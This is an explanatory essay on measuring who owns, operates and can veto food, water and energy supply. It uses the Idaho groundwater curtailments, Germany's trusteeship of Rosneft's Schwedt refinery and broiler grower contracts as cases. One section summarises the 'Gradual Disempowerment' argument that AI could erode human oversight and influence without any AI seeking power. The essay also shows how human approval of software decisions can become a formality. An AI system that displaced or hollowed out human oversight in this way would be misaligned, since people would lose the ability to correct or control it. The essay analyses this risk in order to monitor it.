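# Who owns and who controls food, water and energy supply: how to measure it

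## What is being tracked, and why?

Companies, public bodies and private individuals own the equipment in food, water and energy supply chains, run it from day to day, or hold a right to stop it. Regulators already track some of this, as when competition authorities measure market shares, farm agencies survey land, and energy ministries list power plants. Research on artificial intelligence gives a newer reason to track it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their say over the economy, culture and the state without any dramatic seizure of power, by handing decisions to AI systems bit by bit. If this is right, early signs should appear in records of who owns and who runs the systems behind *material security*, meaning reliable access to enough food, safe water and energy to live.

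### The three chains

A food supply chain begins with land, whose owner or tenant decides what to grow. Makers of inputs such as seed, fertiliser, pesticides, feed and machinery decide what to sell and on what terms. Traders buy the harvest, store it and choose when and where to ship it. Processors such as mills, dairies and slaughterhouses decide which grades to accept and how much to process each day. Retailers decide what to stock, what to charge and how much to reorder.

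Water supply depends first on rights to take a given amount from a river or aquifer, and on whoever ranks those rights in a shortage. Abstraction is the taking of water through a pump, canal gate or intake pipe, and someone has to decide when it happens. At the treatment works, operators choose which sources to blend and how much chemical to add. In the pipe network, they set pressures and reservoir levels and decide which district loses water first in a shortage. Most irrigation water goes straight from the source to the field without passing through a treatment works.

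Energy supply chains start with fuel producers, who decide which wells or mines to work and whom to supply, though wind and solar plants need no fuel supplier. The next decision is whether each power plant runs and how hard. Supply on the grid has to match demand from second to second. A *system operator*, the body that runs a power grid in real time, keeps the two matched, often without owning the plants on the grid. It does this mainly through *dispatch*, which means instructing power plants, batteries and other resources how much to produce or consume. Retailers set tariffs, sign up customers and disconnect some of those who do not pay.

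The food, water and energy supply chains overlap constantly. An irrigation pump, for example, uses electricity to lift the water for a crop.

### One pump, four positions

Take a farmer on the Eastern Snake Plain in southern Idaho who owns a well and an electric pump that draws 100 kilowatts.

*Participation* means working in, selling to, buying from or depending on a supply chain, with or without any say over it. The farmhand who moves the sprinkler pipes participates, as do the dairy that buys the hay and the family that drinks the milk, although none of them can start the irrigation pump.

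*Ownership* is legal title to an asset, or to shares in the company that holds it. A farmer's title to a pump is worth little by itself, because running the pump also takes water and power. The right to take water is separate property with its own date and limits, and someone else owns the power line.

*Operational control* is the power to decide what an asset does from hour to hour. Most farmers exercise it by eye. Of the 2,362 Pennsylvania farms that reported how they decided when to irrigate, 2,095 looked at the condition of the crop, 130 used soil moisture sensors, and 41 started when their neighbours did, according to Penn State Extension's *2023 Agriculture Irrigation and Water Management Survey* (a farm could name several methods). The national table behind such figures, USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Methods Used in Deciding When to Irrigate*, has a column for computer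 simulation models, so federal statistics could show a move towards software.

Operational control can shift while the owner stays the same. *Development of a Smart Autonomous Irrigation System Using Iot and AI* (2025) describes a small prototype with three modes on a phone app. In manual mode the farmer controls the watering, in automatic mode sensor readings trigger it, and in AI-driven mode a neural network trained on past readings predicts when the field needs it. A farmer who leaves manual mode still owns everything and can switch back, but the *automated decision share*, the fraction of decisions carried out without a person approving each one, rises from zero to nearly 100%. A clockwork timer would have the same effect, so a high share does not by itself show that an AI system has taken anything over.

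*Veto power* is the power to block, stop or reverse a decision but not to make it. Several parties can hold it over this one pump.

Idaho Power, an electricity company, pays irrigators who let it switch off their pumps by remote signal when summer demand is high. Under the 2025 terms in its *About the Program*, the company can do this for up to four hours a day and sixty hours a season. The farmer can refuse by telephone for a fee of $6.25 per kilowatt of billed demand on the standard option, or $625 for a pump billed at 100 kilowatts. That call is an *override*, meaning one use of the power to change or stop a decision that a machine or another party has made. In a system emergency, the company may switch off the pump outside those limits and pay nothing. The scheme is voluntary and takes up few hours of any one farmer's season, but a 2023 filing at the Idaho Public Utilities Commission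 records it as the utility's largest programme for cutting peak demand.

The state holds a stronger veto. The aquifer feeds the Snake River, so pumping can deprive canal companies with older rights, which take priority under Idaho's rule of "first in time, first in right" (Idaho Department of Water Resources, *IDWR Agents will be Reaching Out to Groundwater Users*, 2026). Idaho Department of Water Resources' *SWC Delivery Call Overview* (2026) reports that on 14 May 2026 the department's director ordered listed holders of groundwater rights dated after 11 October 1900 to stop pumping unless they were offsetting the harm to senior users under an approved mitigation plan. The order reached 924 rights and 736 people, according to East Idaho News' *Curtailment order targets 924 groundwater rights across eastern Idaho* (2026). In June the director added six rights that the list had missed, one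 of them for about 1.4 litres a second. Idaho Department of Water Resources' *Order Amending Curtailment List to Include Unmitigated Ground Water Rights* (2026) quotes the statute that gives him "direction and control" of the distribution of water to canals, ditches and pumps. He can stop the farmer's pump, but the farmer still decides what to plant and whether to irrigate it on a day when water is available.

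Other water users can hold an indirect veto over a farmer's supply. Under an earlier order, farmers in Butte County could resume pumping by joining a 2024 mitigation plan, but the chairman of one groundwater district said that the plan's original signatories had to agree to let them in. East Idaho News' *‘Extortion’ claims fly as groundwater users in Butte County face curtailment order* (2026) quotes a lawyer for the groundwater users as saying that the chairman's district and its neighbours had signed on 31 March 2026. The Surface Water Coalition, which represents canal companies and irrigation districts with senior rights, had not. Its president replied that the groundwater side had rushed the process, and that curtailment is never the coalition's decision because the law requires it. He may well be right about the law, but needing the coalition's signature still gives it a veto, whatever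 its reason for not signing. After the Idaho Department of Water Resources declined to suspend the order, the head of the groundwater users' association complained that farmers had planted their crops and "still can't turn on a pump", according to Local News 8's *IDWR denies stay on water curtailment, leaving Butte County crops at risk* (2026).

The electricity company is also involved in water supply. *Snake River Trust Curtailments Avoided For The Summer* (Vaagen, 2026) reported that a deal between the state and Idaho Power spared more than 4,000 holders of Snake River water rights from curtailment in 2026.

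*Decision control* combines operational control and veto power. The farmer has most of it on an ordinary June morning, but loses it under a curtailment order while still having the pump.

### Why AI might change who has a say

No AI system is involved in the Idaho dispute, and people there know whom to call, sue or vote out. *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, raises the concern that this may not last. That concern rests on a claim about why large systems serve people at all.

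Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states mostly deliver what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems run on human labour and thought. For example, a state that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has reason to educate them. In the food chain, shoppers can count on finding coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and shoppers can pay for it mainly because they too do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP, and labour receives around 60 per cent.

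AI could remove the need for people in this arrangement. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved into more complex ones. If AI systems can do nearly all cognitive work better or more cheaply, wages stop being households' main source of income, strikes become less effective, and consumers have less influence over what firms produce. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, because companies that insist on close human oversight lose ground to rivals that don't. Similar pressures act on governments and culture, so the institutions that might have corrected the economy weaken too. In the milder version, people stay prosperous but lose influence, and the change is hard to see because economic growth looks healthy. In the harsher version, they struggle to meet basic needs.

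Kulveit and colleagues argue that dependence on human labour gave people some minimum protection, because systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. They acknowledge that genocide and human trafficking still happened in societies that relied on human work throughout. Their claim is a large historical generalisation that they argue for more than they test, and they concede that nobody has seen a society that doesn't rely on human labour. They also accept that people could live on shares or redistributed taxes instead of wages, but still expect people's part in economic decisions to dwindle. Their argument therefore depends on two conditions that could be monitored: AI replaces human work across the board, and income without work brings people little influence.

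In section 6.2.1 of their paper, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP as a category distinct from labour and capital, alongside labour's share. To measure control over economic decisions, they propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries. They provide no data or definitions for these measures, so it is unclear which decisions count as major, or who mainly made a decision when software drafts it and a manager signs it. For example, a supermarket buyer might approve five hundred machine-written orders in a morning, and all of them would formally be human decisions.

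Later work has made only partial progress. In January, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) noted how little empirical study there had been of AI's effect on human empowerment. It measured that effect in people's conversations with AI assistants, not in settings like a water company's control room. In June, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) called for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment, which was still missing even for military systems alone. In October, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposed a 0-to-1 score for human agency, but left open how influence is spread among people and which decisions they can still contest. It also noted that people delegate decisions all the time and keep the means to change the rules, which applies to the pump as well. The share of decisions that are automated therefore means little without knowing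 who can override the machine.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of market concentration is the four-firm share, which adds up the market shares of the four largest firms. The textbook publisher OpenStax describes concentration ratios of this kind as an early attempt to gauge monopoly power. They are crude because they ignore how the largest firms divide their combined share. *Antitrust Basics*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, compares a market of four firms with 25 per cent each to one where a single firm has 97 per cent and three others have 1 per cent each. The four-firm share is 100 per cent in both.

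The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI) separates them. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all holders, and reaches 10,000 when there is a single holder. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of a market with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, which scores 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. Squaring gives the biggest holders extra weight. Ten equal firms score 1,000, as in the Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000). Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. That number is slightly less than four for a score of 2,600, and barely more than one for the market with the 97 per cent firm, which scores 9,412.

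American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. That cutoff is a convention. The threshold for presuming a merger illegal was 2,500 in the 2010 guidelines and fell to 1,800 in 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A market of five equal firms scores 2,000, so it exceeds the threshold only under the newer guidelines.

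The Gini coefficient, familiar from income statistics, measures inequality among holders. It is the average gap between the holdings of two holders drawn at random, allowing the same one twice, divided by twice the average holding. Zero means everyone holds the same amount, and values close to 1 mean a few out of many hold nearly everything.

| Shares of the market (%) | Four-firm share (%) | HHI | Gini |
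|---|---|---|---|
| Ten firms with 10 each | 40 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Four firms with 25 each | 100 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 30, 30, 20, 20 | 100 | 2,600 | 0.10 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 9,412 | 0.72 |
| One firm with 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 |

The bottom row looks absurd, but it shows where the Gini coefficient can mislead. When a monopolist is the only owner counted, there is no inequality among owners to measure. The coefficient depends on who is counted. If four farms split all the land in a district equally, the Gini coefficient among landowners is 0. If all hundred households in the district are counted, including the ninety-six without land, it is 0.96. The HHI is 2,500 either way, because the landless households have shares of zero, which add nothing when squared.

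All three measures work on any set of shares, not only shares of ownership. If ten neighbours each own one of ten identical irrigation pumps, the HHI for ownership is 1,000. If all ten enrol in Idaho Power's scheme, ownership stays the same, but the HHI for the power to switch the pumps off remotely is 10,000, although an owner can opt out by phoning and paying a fee.

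## How do ownership, operational control and veto power differ?

Ten irrigation pumps can have ten owners but be controlled by a single remote switch, so a concentration index means little unless we know which power it measures. Economists and political scientists have worked to distinguish these powers since the 1930s. They wrote mostly about companies and fisheries, but their distinctions also apply to refineries and power grids.

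### Owning without directing

In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means published *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, describe it as the first systematic record of how far ownership and control had separated in large American companies. Berle and Means listed the companies' largest shareholders and their holdings, and found that top managers often owned very little of the stock. They also described pyramids, in which one company controls a second that controls a third. Someone who owns 51 per cent at each of three levels controls the bottom company but has a claim to only about 13 per cent of its value.

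The gap between ownership and control matters because managers and owners want different things. A manager who owns 1 per cent of a company loses one cent when it loses a dollar, but keeps the whole dollar if he diverts it to himself. Berle and Means thought only the law could stop that. Later economists, led by Michael Jensen and William Meckling in 1976, put more faith in markets, especially takeovers. According to Ma and Shleifer, 143 companies in the Fortune 500, or 28 per cent, lost their independence in the takeover boom of the 1980s. So shareholders who cannot direct a company can still sell it to someone who will replace its managers. But this is slow and does not affect whether a power plant runs tonight. The gap also makes it hard to tell how much control large investors get from their stakes in competing utilities.

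Ownership also divides into smaller rights. Schlager and Ostrom's *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992) distinguishes five for shared resources such as fishing grounds. Access is the right to enter, and withdrawal is the right to take out fish, water or other products. Management is the right to make rules about how, when and where people may take them. Exclusion is the right to decide who may enter. Alienation is the right to sell or lease the rights of management or exclusion. People can hold these rights in many combinations, but in fisheries, those who hold a later right in this list tend to hold the earlier ones too.

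| Position | Access and withdrawal | Management | Exclusion | Alienation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised user | Yes | No | No | No | Salmon and herring permit holders, Alaska |
| Claimant | Yes | Yes | No | No | Net fishers of Jambudwip, India |
| Proprietor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Cod trap fishers, Newfoundland |
| Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lobster fishers of Ascension Bay, Mexico |

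The Alaskan fishery is the hardest case for measuring control by counting titles. Permit holders could sell their permits freely, but a state commission decided how many permits existed, and the holders had no direct part in making the rules. A permit register could show hundreds of small holders even though one body made every decision about the fishery. The Jambudwip fishers could not keep newcomers out, but they worked out their own rules for where each crew could set its net. Schlager and Ostrom also found that proprietors, who cannot sell their management rights, often have enough reason to invest in a resource for the long term. The right to sell is therefore a poor indicator of the other rights in the bundle.

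An Idaho irrigator has access and withdrawal rights to the aquifer, while the director of the state's water department decides when withdrawal has to stop. Sorting rights in this way shows who makes the rules, but not who makes a particular decision under them or whether a person makes it.

### Who takes which step

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, break a decision into four steps. Initiation is making proposals, ratification is choosing which ones to carry out, implementation is carrying them out, and monitoring is measuring the performance of the people responsible and rewarding them for it. The same people usually initiate and implement, so Fama and Jensen group those two steps as "decision management". They call ratification and monitoring "decision control". This use of the term is narrower than the one applied to the Idaho farmer, whose decision control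 included running the pump.

In an invented example, a system operator's forecast shows at noon that the grid will be 200 megawatts short at six in the evening. Software compares the plants that could fill the gap and proposes starting a gas plant that needs two hours to warm up (initiation). An engineer at the control desk accepts the proposal (ratification). At four o'clock, the software sends the instruction and the plant's own controls run the start-up sequence (implementation). The next day, analysts check whether the plant supplied the power and whether a cheaper one was available (monitoring).

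Software already performs two of the four steps here, but the automated decision share is zero because the engineer approved the order. If the engineer's approval is no longer required, the share rises to 100 per cent, even though the software does little more than before. People still monitor the software and can change or replace it if it keeps choosing badly, but only after the plant has burnt the fuel. A second program could take over the monitoring, leaving people to set the goals and decide whether to keep either program.

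The roles can also be reversed. If the engineer proposes the start and a safety system refuses it because boiler pressure is too high, the person has initiated the decision and the machine has vetoed it. Few people would object to that, but a count of automated vetoes would still need to separate such cases from those where software blocks a decision because of cost.

Fama and Jensen expect organisations to separate these steps when the people who manage decisions don't bear most of the financial consequences. Otherwise managers could approve their own bad ideas at someone else's expense, and the organisation would lose out to better-run rivals. Small businesses can do without the separation because the person who decides also pays, as on most family farms. Software bears none of the consequences of a bad start order, so by the same reasoning somebody else should ratify and monitor what it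 does.

Fama and Jensen's account, in which competition favors companies with oversight, seems to contradict Kulveit and colleagues, who think competition will hurt companies that keep people closely involved. Both could be right. Fama and Jensen's argument requires different parties to propose and approve a decision, but a second program might do the approving at lower cost than an engineer. A company could then keep all its checks and balances without people carrying them out.

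Keeping a person in the approval step may not achieve much either. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In their model, a subordinate looks for a good project to propose, and a superior can always overrule him. She does so if she has learned enough to know that another project suits her better. Otherwise she approves his proposal, because an alternative picked in ignorance could easily be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

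A supervisor can have formal authority over every decision but make few of them herself. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that software identifies a workable plan for the grid in 90 per cent of cases, and that the supervisor independently works out the best plan in 10 per cent. She decides in that 10 per cent. In another 81 per cent, the software's proposal goes through because she has nothing better to go on, and in the remaining 9 per cent neither has a plan. The supermarket buyer who approves machine-written orders is probably in a similar position.

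The model also shows that the same *override share*, the fraction of automated decisions that people change or block, can come from excellent supervision of good software or from hardly any supervision of much worse software. Suppose the software makes the choice a supervisor would want 80 per cent of the time, but she understands only a tenth of its proposals. She overrules a fifth of those she understands, so the override share is 2 per cent. It would also be 2 per cent if she understood every proposal and the software matched her wishes 98 per cent of the time. An operator could tell these cases apart by adding deliberately bad proposals to the queue and counting how many the supervisor catches.

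Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect to fail. A superior may also step in only on important matters, to avoid discouraging initiative, which would lower the count without any loss of authority. Their paper is mainly theory, and they admit that systematic evidence on real authority is hard to find. It is also about people, whose private interests include careers and an easier life. Software has no such interests, so the question for software is how closely its programmed objective fits what the supervisor wants.

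### Rosneft's German refineries

Germany's treatment of the Russian oil company Rosneft shows how far these powers can separate. The Russian state has a controlling interest in Rosneft, which owns two companies in Berlin, Rosneft Deutschland and RN Refining & Marketing. Together they hold 54.17 per cent of the PCK refinery at Schwedt, in north-east Germany. Rosneft Deutschland also has stakes in refineries in Karlsruhe and Bavaria and in several pipelines. Schwedt matters most because it provides more than 90 per cent of the petrol, diesel, kerosene and heating oil for Berlin and Brandenburg, where over six million people live, according to AFP's *Allemagne* (2026).

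On 16 September 2022, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the German economy ministry placed both companies under the trusteeship of the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of energy networks. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Hinweise zu Rosneft Deutschland GmbH und RN Refining & Marketing GmbH* (2026), the ministry did so because business partners were cutting ties with the companies and some refused services that critical operations depended on, which put fuel supplies in the north-east at risk.

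Rosneft still owns its two German subsidiaries but can no longer give them instructions. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal agency, votes Rosneft's shares in them, has appointed their managing directors and makes sure that money doesn't drain out of them. PCK's own managers and about 1,200 employees still run the Schwedt refinery, where Rosneft Deutschland still has crude oil processed and sells its share of the products.

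None of the owners can sell freely. The two companies need the Bundesnetzagentur's consent to dispose of their assets. Rosneft can still name a price for its stake, and taz's *Enteignung von PCK Raffinerie in Schwedt* (2026) reports that it has asked for six billion dollars in the past. Christian Görke, a member of parliament for the Left party, called that price absurd and wants the state to nationalise the stake. The government could become the owner against Rosneft's will only by expropriating the stake, and AFP reports that it won't do so for fear of Russian reprisals. Shell owns a minority stake in PCK and has been trying to sell it for years. trend's *Shell beendete Gespräche mit Unimot über Schwedt-Anteil* (2026) reports that a sale to a subsidiary of the Estonian energy trader Liwathon failed in 2021 because Rosneft had a right to buy the stake first. Later attempts to sell to the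 British company Prax and the fuel company Unimot also failed.

Several outsiders can block oil supplies or investment at the Schwedt refinery without owning or running it. The Russian government controls access to the Druzhba pipeline, which had carried Kazakh oil to the refinery since 2023. Russia stopped these deliveries from 1 May 2026, citing technical problems. The refinery had processed 2.15 million tonnes of Kazakh crude in 2025, about a fifth of its feed, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *German government intervenes to save PCK Schwedt refinery* (2026). The European Commission has not approved €400 million in German state aid to upgrade the pipeline from the port of Rostock, because Rosneft might benefit.

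The United States can also block business with the refinery through sanctions. It sanctioned Rosneft in October 2025 but exempted Rosneft's German companies until 29 April 2026, and on 5 March 2026 it made the exemption indefinite (Kędzierski, 2026, *The indefinite derogation of Rosneft's German assets from US sanctions*). The head of PCK's works council told AFP that Microsoft and Honeywell had announced they were pulling out for fear of sanctions. Manufacturers that can switch off equipment remotely have a more direct veto.

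The Federal Administrative Court upheld Germany's trusteeship over the two companies in March 2023, but the government had to renew it every six months. The September 2025 extension was the sixth, according to OSW's *Germany* (2025). On 28 February 2026 the economy ministry replaced the temporary trusteeship with one under foreign trade law that has no set end date. EU sanctions would ban business with the companies without a trusteeship or a similar barrier to keep the Russian owner out. The Bundesnetzagentur says the new trusteeship will end when the ban does.

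Rosneft sued over the open-ended trusteeship, but the case is on hold, according to a German government answer that *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026) reported in October. At the end of November, Berliner Zeitung's *Trotz US-Sanktionen* (2026) reported that the Rosneft companies still owned about 54 per cent of PCK, with the Bundesnetzagentur in control.

A concentration index would not have shown this change in control. Rosneft's stake adds about 2,934 points (54.17 squared) to the refinery's ownership HHI, the same as before September 2022. An index of voting power would not have changed either, because one party still controls the same block of votes, although that party is now a German regulator instead of a Russian oil company. The HHI does not identify the owners, so a tracker also needs to record who votes the shares and who appoints the managers.

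### When a veto is weak and when it is strong

The outsiders at the Schwedt refinery can block decisions but can't run the plant. The value of that veto depends on what happens after they refuse and who pays for the delay.

In the example of the evening when the grid is 200 megawatts short, doing nothing would mean power cuts costing €100,000, and the cheapest plant could fill the gap for €30,000. The software proposes a plant that costs €90,000. A supervisor who can only accept or refuse should accept, since refusing costs more. Her veto protects her only from proposals worse than a power cut. If she could propose a plant herself and knew about the cheapest one, she would save €60,000.

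A good backup also makes a veto stronger. If a battery could cover the shortfall for €35,000, the supervisor could refuse anything more expensive. *Manual fallback*, the ability to keep a service running by hand when its automated system is off, likewise strengthens an operator's veto over software. An operator who can run the waterworks by hand for a week can switch the software off, while one who can manage only an hour will usually have to accept its output.

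An uninformed veto holder can sometimes still influence a decision. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the superior's formal authority has no effect when she is uninformed, because she prefers any workable project to none. They add an exception for cases where some projects would do real harm and she can check the facts she is given. She can then withhold approval until the subordinate proves that his proposal is not one of the harmful ones. Similarly, a grid supervisor could refuse every start order that arrives without evidence that the extra power won't overload a line. She could do this without a plan of her own, as long as she could check the evidence.

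A veto can block funding without changing ownership, as the European Commission's position on the Schwedt refinery shows. By withholding approval, the Commission has kept €400 million from the refinery, whose main shareholder is Rosneft. Rosneft remains because the German government prefers the present arrangement, even without the money, to expropriation.

The Commission's veto has been much more effective on the pipeline, because waiting hurts the refinery more than it hurts the Commission. The Commission doesn't even have to reject the aid application, which the German government told Görke was lying dormant in Brussels, according to taz. The newspaper also reported that the existing pipeline from Rostock was full. The Idaho canal companies were in a similar position when they had not signed the mitigation plan. The groundwater farmers lost part of a growing season with every week of delay,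 while the canal companies could wait. A veto holder in that position doesn't need to propose anything, because the other side has a strong reason to improve its offer.

The advantage shrinks if the other side can get supplies another way. After Russia stopped the Kazakh oil, PCK brought in more crude through Rostock and the Polish port of Gdańsk. In July the economy ministry told taz that the refinery was running at a stable 85 to 90 per cent of capacity. Stopping the oil cut off a fifth of the refinery's feed, which was a serious loss, but it did not give Russia the power to close the refinery.

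A veto holder who loses out from delay is under pressure to approve proposals without checking them. Aghion and Tirole model a superior who can keep investigating a proposal while the benefits of acting shrink. Suppose that a typical proposal delivers 80 per cent of the best possible benefit, and that she has a 5 per cent chance of finding the best option in the first minute. Waiting that minute loses her 80 per cent of one minute's benefit. Searching gives her a 5 per cent chance of gaining the missing 20 per cent for all the time that remains, which is worth 1 per cent of a minute's benefit for each minute left. She therefore gains from checking only if the decision will matter for more than 80 minutes. If it will matter for less time, she does best to approve at once, so a human veto is most likely to be a formality in the fastest decisions.

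The power to reverse a decision is weaker than the power to refuse it in advance, although both count as veto power. If shutting down a plant that has just started costs €20,000, a sensible supervisor will not reverse a mistake that costs less than that.

Sharing a veto among more people can make it easier or harder to overrule the software, depending on how many of them must agree to use it. If any one of three managers can block a start order, the software's proposals need broad support. If all three must agree before anyone can switch the software off, a single reluctant manager can keep it running.

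## Why is taking part in a supply chain not the same as controlling it?

Managers who share a veto at least have a recognised right to refuse. Most people in a supply chain have no such right over the decisions that affect them, but they can still quit, sell to someone else, shop elsewhere or vote. These options give a person or group control over a decision if choosing differently would change the outcome and they could bear the resulting losses. If either condition fails, they are participating without controlling that decision.

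Suppose a slaughterhouse has 1,000 workers and needs 700 of them to keep running. If one worker quits, the plant still processes as many birds as before. If 400 union members walk out, the line stops, so the union passes the first part of the test. Whether it passes the second depends on how long its members can live without wages. Now suppose that new machines let the plant run with 200 people. The same strike no longer stops the line, even though the right to strike hasn't changed. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people across the whole economy will lose leverage in this way as AI reduces dependence on human labour.

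Farmers usually control what they plant but not what they earn from it. A wheat grower who holds back 100 tonnes will not change the world price, and the trader will buy from a neighbour instead. A single score for farmers' control would hide this difference, so any measure of control has to specify which decision it covers.

A customer can easily switch supermarkets, which changes what she eats but not the supermarket's prices. Prices might fall if a tenth of the customers left, but they could leave only if another shop were near enough to serve them.

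The test has to cover groups as well as individuals, as voting shows. If a candidate wins by 1,000 votes, no single supporter changed the result, but her supporters together decided it. A group only counts if its members can act together. A million shoppers who would each like cheaper bread have no control over its price until something organises them. An election organises voters by having them all answer the same question on the same day, but they mostly choose who will make the rules for a grid or a river, and do not choose which power plant starts tonight.

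Answering the second question requires a cut-off for how much people can bear to lose. One option is to call a loss bearable if the person would still have enough food, safe water and energy afterwards. That is too lenient for most purposes, because losing a farm would count as bearable if the farmer found a job in town. A stricter cut-off might be three months' income. Either would be a convention, like the score at which American authorities call a market highly concentrated, but whoever runs a tracker should choose one and keep to it.

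### Chicken farmers and their contracts

American chicken farmers can own valuable land and buildings without controlling the supply chain. In 2020, 99.5 per cent of the country's broilers (chickens raised for meat), by value, were raised under production contracts (Whitt, 2022, *Fees paid to growers for raising broiler chickens varied widely in 2020*). Under these contracts, a farmer earns a fee for raising chickens that belong to a company called an integrator, so named because it manages every stage of the supply chain. The integrator provides the chicks and feed, while the farmer provides the housing, equipment, utilities and labour, and takes on the debt.

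The grower has operational control over the birds' daily care. The integrator decides which chicks he gets, what they eat and whether he gets another flock. A grower who refuses a flock has little effect on an integrator that can send the chicks to another farm. Investigate Midwest's *Chicken farms are getting bigger and bigger — and fewer and fewer* (2024) reports that the number of broiler farms fell by 32 per cent between 2002 and 2022, from more than 20,000, while the number of birds they raised grew by 6 per cent. Those farms did not all leave at once, so their departure is weak evidence of what growers could achieve together.

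Leaving is also expensive. USDA Economic Research Service's *Broiler contracts often specify very short durations* (2011) explains that chicken houses cost a lot, last for many years and have few other uses. In 2006, 45 per cent of growers had flock-to-flock contracts, which covered only the birds then in their houses and lasted five to ten weeks, yet growers had spent an average of 13 years with the same integrator. A 2022 report for the National Chicken Council, the industry's trade body, put the flock-to-flock share at 32.3 per cent. Both sides are formally free to leave when a short contract ends, but the company risks losing one farm among many, while the grower risks losing the income that pays for the houses. Petfood Industry's *Contracts help farmers and broiler chicken companies* presents short contracts as freedom to change companies. In 2023 Koch Foods resolved charges that it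 had imposed excessive termination fees on growers seeking other contracts, according to RFD-TV's *USDA rolls out a third rule under the Packers and Stockyards Act*.

Integrators set growers' pay by ranking them against each other, a system often called a tournament. Each integrator compares growers who deliver birds to the same plant in the same week on how many birds died and how much feed the rest needed to gain weight. Base pay is around six cents a pound, according to the advocacy news site Sentient Media.

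Suppose three growers each deliver 500,000 pounds of chicken, and the chicks and feed the company supplies to them cost it 30, 32 and 34 cents per pound of chicken. In a simple version of the tournament, the company starts from a base pay of 6 cents a pound and adds or subtracts the amount by which each grower's cost is below or above the average. The growers then earn 8, 6 and 4 cents a pound, or $40,000, $30,000 and $20,000. If all three cut the cost by 2 cents a pound, the average also falls by 2 cents, so their pay stays the same and the company saves $30,000. A grower can earn more by beating the other two, but the three cannot raise their total pay by becoming more efficient.

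The same arithmetic protects growers when a heatwave hits every farm equally, because nobody's ranking changes, but it does not protect a grower who receives weak chicks. Contracts also shield growers from swings in the price of chicken, and *Contract chicken growers*, on the industry website Chicken Check In, claims they remove about 97 per cent of the economic risk. The USDA Economic Research Service agrees that contracts greatly reduce price risk, but notes they can introduce other risks, such as having to wait for the next flock. Even if the industry's figure is right, it describes how steady a grower's income is, not how much control the grower has. An employee on a fixed salary also has little price risk but may have no say in the business.

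A federal rule published in January 2025 would bar companies from cutting a grower's pay because of a low ranking. The third grower in the example would get 6 cents instead of 4, and the first could still earn a bonus. The rule would also presume a violation if ranking-based payments exceeded a threshold, require companies to compare growers fairly, and make them disclose more when they ask growers for new investment. It was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, but the US Department of Agriculture postponed it to 31 December 2027 (Federal Register, 2026). The National Chicken Council, a trade body, says in *Trump Administration Delays Biden-Era Poultry Payment Rule* (2026) that the rule would have effectively banned performance bonuses and required companies to pay all growers the same rate. This is an overstatement, because the rule bans deductions but allows bonuses. A 2022 legal settlement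 already imposes similar limits in part of the industry, including a cap on ranking-based pay at 25 per cent of grower pay.

The department received more than 2,800 comments on the delay. About 2,700 opposed it, some 2,600 of them form letters, and about a dozen supported it. The department went ahead with the delay, citing the rule's costs, unresolved legal and policy issues, and a statement from Congress encouraging a delay. Agencies are not supposed to decide by counting letters, but the result shows that many people can take part in a decision without controlling it. One commenter said the department could hardly learn how the rule would affect growers by asking them, because growers feared retaliation from the companies.

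Two other rules are at risk. One makes companies tell growers about past payments, lawsuits and how many growers leave. The other forbids retaliation against growers for joining an association or exploring business with another company. In July 2026 the administration's regulatory agenda marked both for rescission and the payment rule for delay or withdrawal, according to Wicks, in *Three Biden-era competition rules marked for rescission under Trump Administration's regulatory agenda*, but National Chicken Council's *OIRA Releases 2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda* (2026) lists all three for rescission. The agenda alone does not repeal the rules, because rescinding them requires new rulemaking. Congress also added protections for growers on contract cancellation and arbitration in the 2008 Farm Bill, according to Berry and Rumley of the National Agricultural Law Center. The department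 cannot repeal those by itself.

### Thermostats that customers could not change

Customers in home energy programmes usually keep more control than growers under a broiler contract, because they lose less by refusing. In these programmes, an electricity company pays households to let it adjust their thermostats or draw on their batteries when power is short. Xcel Energy's AC Rewards programme in Colorado gave customers a $100 credit for enrolling and $25 a year. Customers could normally override an adjustment, so they passed both parts of the test for control over the temperature of their own homes.

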